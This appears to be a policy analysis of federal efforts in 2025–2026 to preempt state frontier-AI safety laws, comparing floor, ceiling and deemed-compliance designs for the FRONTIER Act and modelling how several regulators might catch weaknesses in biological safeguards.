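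A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 described California's law as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk, and blamed such laws on people pursuing "fear-based regulatory capture". The final text omits both passages and criticizes only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name. The White House also added the exemptions and limited the task force to laws that conflict with the order's policy.

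These changes gave SB 53 little protection. Commerce must still look for state laws that may force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 is an obvious candidate because it requires developers to publish a safety framework. The FCC's task also remained, and it concerns the same kind of requirement.

### Why the order cannot annul a state law

An executive order can only instruct federal officials. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI explains in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025) that Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, but a president generally cannot do so alone. Bullock analyzed the leaked draft, but the final order kept every step he discussed, and each step needs legal authority from outside the order.

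The task force must persuade a judge, most likely by arguing that a state law burdens trade between states too heavily. The Supreme Court decisions that protect California's DNA screening law also weigh against this argument. Advocates of preemption prefer to cite a 1970 case in which the court struck down a rule that Arizona cantaloupes be packed in Arizona. But that rule served only the reputation of local growers, and the court distinguished it from safety legislation. Bullock, who favors state laws on frontier AI, therefore expects them to survive.

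The FCC option looks even weaker, and people on both sides of the preemption debate agree. The commission can override state law on telecommunications and information services, but under existing precedents AI systems are neither. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who considers it "highly unlikely" that the FCC would succeed. The FTC's statement could influence later lawsuits but generally could not displace a state law by itself.

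Threatening to withhold federal money may be more effective than any of these arguments. An estimated $21 billion or more of the $42.45 billion broadband program was not needed for building networks, and Commerce could try to withhold that part. States would have a plausible case against this, since a federal court ruled in November 2025 that the Transportation Department could not make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. But the threat of waiting years for the money could be enough to discourage a legislature. Two commentators whom Bullock quotes expected small conservative states to need the funds and California and New York to manage without them. If they are right, the threat would affect states considering a frontier law more than states that already have one.

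### What came of it in the first year

The clearest results are in Colorado. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over the state's discrimination law, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FTC voted on July 1 to seek comments on a proposed statement, almost four months after its deadline, and the statement was still a proposal in late November.

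Opponents could one day use the FTC's theory to challenge a state law requiring models to refuse accurate answers about dangerous pathogens, arguing that the law forces a change to truthful output. This argument looks weak because a refusal doesn't deceive anyone, and none of the three state laws on catastrophic risk requires refusals.

Broadband Breakfast's account of the year mentions lawsuits only over Colorado's law. It reports no federal action against SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois' SB 315. It also does not report what became of the Commerce list, the broadband notice or the FCC proceeding, so it does not show whether Commerce listed any of the three laws as onerous. States were resisting by June. That month, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the administration's effort as stalled in the courts. Colorado's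 attorney general had threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had also objected. Illinois passed SB 315 months after Trump signed the order.

The administration appears to have had more success with a letter opposing Utah's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On February 12 a White House office wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the next session, Keith reports. Other objections may have contributed to the bill's failure. Still, federal pressure should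 work best in a state like Utah, and Utah ended the year without a frontier law.

### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

The first major proposal in Congress, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation attached to the 2025 budget bill, would have removed state rules without replacing them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove it from the bill. Had it passed, it would probably have blocked SB 53, which California's governor signed that September. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that sought a minimally burdensome national standard. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection".

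*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a change in federal attitudes to April 2026, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to discuss testing models before release. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, cited Mythos as her reason for joining Republican Jay Obernolte on a federal bill. Cybersecurity drove this shift more than biology did, and the voluntary testing program the White House ordered in June concerns offensive hacking.

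Obernolte and Trahan released their Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4. They then divided it so that different House committees could consider its parts, and introduced the safety rules on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The two versions would treat the states differently:

| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Any that "specifically" regulate the development of an AI model | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting |
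| How long | Three years | The sponsors' summary gives no end date |
| Outside checks | A licensed verifier for large developers, every six months | A yearly compliance audit for large developers, and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier for very large ones |
| Stolen model weights | Reportable even if nobody is hurt | Same |

The June draft would have treated biological safeguards differently depending on whether they apply before or after a model's release. Its definition of development, which Bullock quotes, covers training, fine-tuning and the tests a developer uses to decide whether to release a model. State rules on refusal training, capability tests or removing dangerous material from training data would clearly fall under it. Classifiers, account monitoring and vetted access operate after release, so states might still have been able to regulate them. But Bullock expects judges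 to look at what a law does in practice. If a developer could satisfy a state's rule on a released chatbot only by retraining the model, judges would probably treat it as a rule on development.

The draft was also too broad, because it would have overridden laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers who wrote against it. Bullock thought it contained the best federal safety framework so far but judged it harmful overall, mainly because it would have blocked the stricter state laws he expected between 2027 and 2029.

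### What section 9(b) would displace

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower. Under section 9(b), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas in the table. States could keep laws that apply to everyone, rules for companies that only use AI, protections for minors and rules on their own use of AI. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" could be read to spare laws already in force.

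As the summary words it, the clause would override state documentation and reporting requirements, but perhaps not a state requirement for safeguards. For example, a state law requiring every biological classifier to stop 95% of test attacks would not concern transparency, audits or incident reports. No state has such a law, and a developer could argue that it conflicted with the federal standard for acceptable risk. Still, a clause written to fit today's state laws could leave states free to pass the kind of law that would strengthen biological safeguards most.

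In return for replacing state rules, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would strengthen several duties. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. At present, only New York clearly gives a state official that power. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed private verifier to judge whether their safeguards make a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Illinois audit is narrower and checks only whether a developer kept its promises.

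If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. The Secretary could also make an order conditional on "specified safeguards", for example by barring a model from answering virology questions until it had a working classifier. An initial order would be provisional and lapse after 45 days. Fines for ignoring an order could reach $10 million a day for each violation.

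The maximum federal penalty for an ordinary breach is $1 million a day. A developer that spent 30 days running a weaker classifier than it had promised could owe $30 million, which might deter an executive from skipping the work. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, although Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws do not clearly stop an enforcer from counting several violations in one day.

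The bill has weaknesses that matter for biology. Like the state laws, it covers models above 10^26 FLOP. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law if smaller models became dangerous. The bill would still exclude most biological design tools, because it covers only models trained on broad data for general use. The near-miss described earlier, in which a customer tricked a model into giving weapons advice but hurt nobody, would still not count as a critical safety incident, though it might fall under a separate duty to report catastrophic risks.

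### How preemption could outlast the federal duties

The FRONTIER Act would give developers a year after it became law to publish a framework. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, and preemption began that day, the minimum requirements would be due by August 28, 2027, and the frameworks by March 1, 2028. The Illinois audits would never begin, and nobody could enforce a duty to have a framework during that year. Developers would probably keep their safeguards, but one that dropped a promised biological test during that time would break no law on frameworks.

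The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns of this kind of gap, because preemption takes effect quickly while evaluation methods and certified assessors may take years to develop. Congress could close the gap with a one-sentence provision keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it takes effect.

A court could also create a permanent gap by striking down the bill's transparency sections while leaving its bar on state laws in place. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the bill ties preemption to the federal duties. This risk is realistic because the First Amendment argument that Trump's order raises against state disclosure laws would apply equally to a federal one. The post suggests another one-sentence fix, which would void both parts of the law if a court struck down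 either.

### The November plan for a federal floor

Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. On November 19, Trahan published a new summary that would turn section 9(b) into floor preemption, meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

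*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. The Democrats will then hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. They will need Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster, and will be well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto.

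At a Washington panel on December 1, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, urged Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA wanted a "harmonized national approach", which a federal minimum would not guarantee because states could exceed it. Fiefia spoke against broad preemption, but Keith reports that he would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. An outbreak would be one of those risks.

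A floor also requires someone to decide which rule is more protective. A deadline of 72 hours looks stricter than one of 15 days. It is harder to judge a state rule that made developers publish how their biological classifiers perform against each type of attack, because the results could help both outsiders and attackers identify a weak classifier. Judges, few of whom know much about virology, would have to decide unless Congress gave the decision to an agency.

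### Four designs compared

In a hypothetical case that shows how the designs differ, Illinois requires biological classifiers to stop 95% of test attacks, and Congress then passes a law that either sets no requirement or requires 90%.

| Design | Closest real example | Required in Illinois | Required elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling preemption, no federal duty | The 2025 moratorium | Nothing | Nothing |
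| Ceiling preemption, federal duty of 90% | The FRONTIER Act as introduced, for document duties | 90% | 90% |
| Floor preemption, federal duty of 90% | Trahan's November plan | 95% | 90% |
| Deemed compliance, federal duty of 90% | SB 53's clause on incident reports | 90% if Illinois accepts the federal rule, otherwise 95% | 90% |

Blocking state rules without imposing a federal duty is the worst of the four options for biological safeguards, because a developer under commercial pressure could weaken its classifier without breaking any rule on frontier AI. It would also relieve the developer of the least useful paperwork, but that benefit is small.

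If Congress required 98% instead of 90%, a ceiling, a floor and deemed compliance would all result in 98% in every state. The choice between a ceiling and a floor therefore matters only where a state would require more than Congress does. For any given federal rule, a floor protects people at least as well as a ceiling.

However, the federal rule may not be the same under both. Some legislators and companies would support strong duties only in exchange for a ceiling. Bullock, who opposed the June draft, would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting with strong federal versions. In the example, this would mean giving up 95% in Illinois to get 90% in the 49 other states, which require nothing. Since an attacker can use a model from any state, that could be a good trade, unless developers had already applied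 the Illinois standard everywhere.

Federal rules will probably be stricter than the states' in some ways and laxer in others. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. But the draft's definition of an incident included thefts of model weights that injured nobody, which all three states leave out. For preventing biological misuse, the wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline, because a thief can remove every safeguard long before anyone is hurt.

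Under deemed compliance, a state keeps its law but lets developers comply by following another regime's rule instead. SB 53 has a limited clause like this for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule then counts as complying with the state rule, but if it violates the federal rule, it also violates California law. New York and Illinois have comparable clauses for incident reports.

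This design removes duplicate reports and lets the state keep its power to act. If a later administration weakened the federal rule, California could withdraw the designation. The effect on safeguards depends on which substitutes the state accepts. OpenAI proposed two to California, the EU Code and a federal safety agreement. The EU Code is stricter than SB 53 on biological safeguards, but a later administration could strip the federal agreement of its requirements.

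### The case for one federal regulator

A federal agency can get information about biological weapons that a state cannot. Intelligence agencies may learn which pathogen a terrorist group has tried to grow and what problem it could not solve. Testers with security clearances could check whether a new model solves that problem and, if so, tell the developer to block those answers. An emergency office in California or an auditor hired under Illinois law would have to rely on published research.

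Bullock adds that federal agencies have decades of experience writing technical rules. Illinois' law does not explicitly empower the state to write detailed rules for its audits, so auditors have to follow "generally accepted" standards in a field that has hardly any. Developers will also pay the auditors, which rewards auditors who cause the least trouble. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license verifiers, check their independence and revoke the licences of verifiers whose methods had become obsolete.

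The same argument applies to safety frameworks. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones" framework, and he sees no realistic way for California to demand a better one. A federal agency with the power to set minimum standards for frameworks could require xAI to explain which biological tests it runs and what score would lead it to delay a release.

A single reporting channel could also help officials connect events that look harmless separately. An attacker might ask one company's model about growing a virus and another's about storing it. California would receive incident reports from both companies, but a federal office could more easily compare them with a suspicious DNA order reported to the FBI or with foreign intelligence. A single channel would also spare a developer's few biologists from answering several sets of questions during an emergency.

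Much of this capacity does not exist yet. As of June, Congress had still not formally authorized the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The June draft of that act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, but Congress would still have had to provide the money separately. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical about AI safety. The case for a federal regulator is strongest if the agency has expert staff and a willing leader, but Congress cannot guarantee that it will have either.

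### The case for several

With only one regulator, a change of government can end a rule everywhere. President Trump ended President Biden's 2023 reporting rules for large and biological models in January 2025 by revoking the executive order that created them, and no state law then required anything similar. California passed SB 53 eight months later, and it has stayed in force even though the Trump administration wanted to challenge laws like it.

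The FRONTIER Act would be harder to reverse than an order, because only Congress can repeal a statute. But a skeptical Secretary of Commerce could leave the strongest parts of the law unused. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would write the rules and license the verifiers, and only the Secretary could issue emergency orders.

Under the bill, state attorneys general could ask to receive reports and could sue developers for violating the federal rules, unless the federal government had already sued over the same violation. Developers would face a single standard instead of conflicting ones, and California could still enforce it if the federal government did not. This would not help if the Under Secretary never wrote a useful rule.

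States can also try out duties before Congress imposes them on everyone, and the federal proposals depend heavily on such trials. Bullock found parts of the June draft copied almost word for word from SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit resembles the one Illinois passed a few weeks earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Virginia is studying whether to license verifiers itself. So far, though, states have shown only that a legislature can pass these duties. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so it isn't yet known whether they will find any weak biological classifiers. A federal ceiling passed in 2027 would end that trial before it produced results.

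Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" when he criticized the June draft, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. How much protection state lawmakers add depends on whether they catch mistakes that federal lawmakers miss.

### What a second regulator is worth

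Suppose a developer's biological classifier has a serious weakness, and each regulator has a chance *p* of finding it. If *n* regulators look independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If *p* = 0.3, each regulator has a 30% chance of finding the weakness. The chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 65.7%. These figures are invented, but they show why several mediocre regulators can be useful together. A single federal agency would need about a 66% chance of finding the weakness to do as well. If it had a 70% chance and the three states kept looking too, the chance that at least one of the four finds it would be about 90%, which is the argument for making the federal standard a floor rather than a ceiling.

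The formula is too generous if regulators share evidence. California, New York and Illinois will mostly read the same framework, and a weakness that the developer left out of it is invisible to all three. Let half of all weaknesses be invisible in this way, and let each regulator have a 60% chance of finding the others. Each one still finds 30% overall, but adding more of them helps much less:

| Regulators | All weaknesses visible | Half invisible to everyone |
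|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

In the last column, even a hundred regulators could not find more than half of the weaknesses, but a regulator with different evidence can find some of the rest. If two regulators read the framework and a third attacks the model itself, with a 30% chance of finding each weakness, together they find 59% of the weaknesses, compared with 47% if all three read the framework. For biological safeguards, then, an outside evaluation under the EU Code or a federal test based on classified intelligence should add more than another state law that requires the same framework.

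Regulators can also miss the same weaknesses even when they look at different evidence. Few people are qualified to test a model's knowledge of virology, so several authorities may hire the same people and repeat their mistakes. A regulator may look less carefully because it assumes another has checked. If *p* fell from 0.3 to 0.2 for that reason, three regulators would find 49% of weaknesses instead of 66%, which is still more than the 30% that one regulator would find at *p* = 0.3.

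False alarms add up in the same way. If each regulator had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a sound classifier inadequate, the chance of at least one false alarm from three regulators would be 14%. The developer's biologists would then spend weeks defending a safeguard that worked, or broaden it and block more vaccine research.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would remove one independent check that counts favourably in the formula. A licensed verifier could not be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Bullock expects the prospect of lawsuits to be the main thing that discourages developers in Illinois from hiring lenient auditors. Under the federal bill, the main risk to a careless verifier would be losing its licence, which only the Under Secretary could revoke.

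The same reasoning applies to political reversals. If each of three governments had a 30% chance of abandoning its rules over the next few years, and each decided independently, the chance that all three would do so is less than 3%. But a threat to withhold federal money could influence several states at once, and a preemption law would displace all three state laws on the same day. The EU is harder for Washington to influence, and Congress cannot override its rules, but those rules protect Americans only as far as developers apply them outside Europe.
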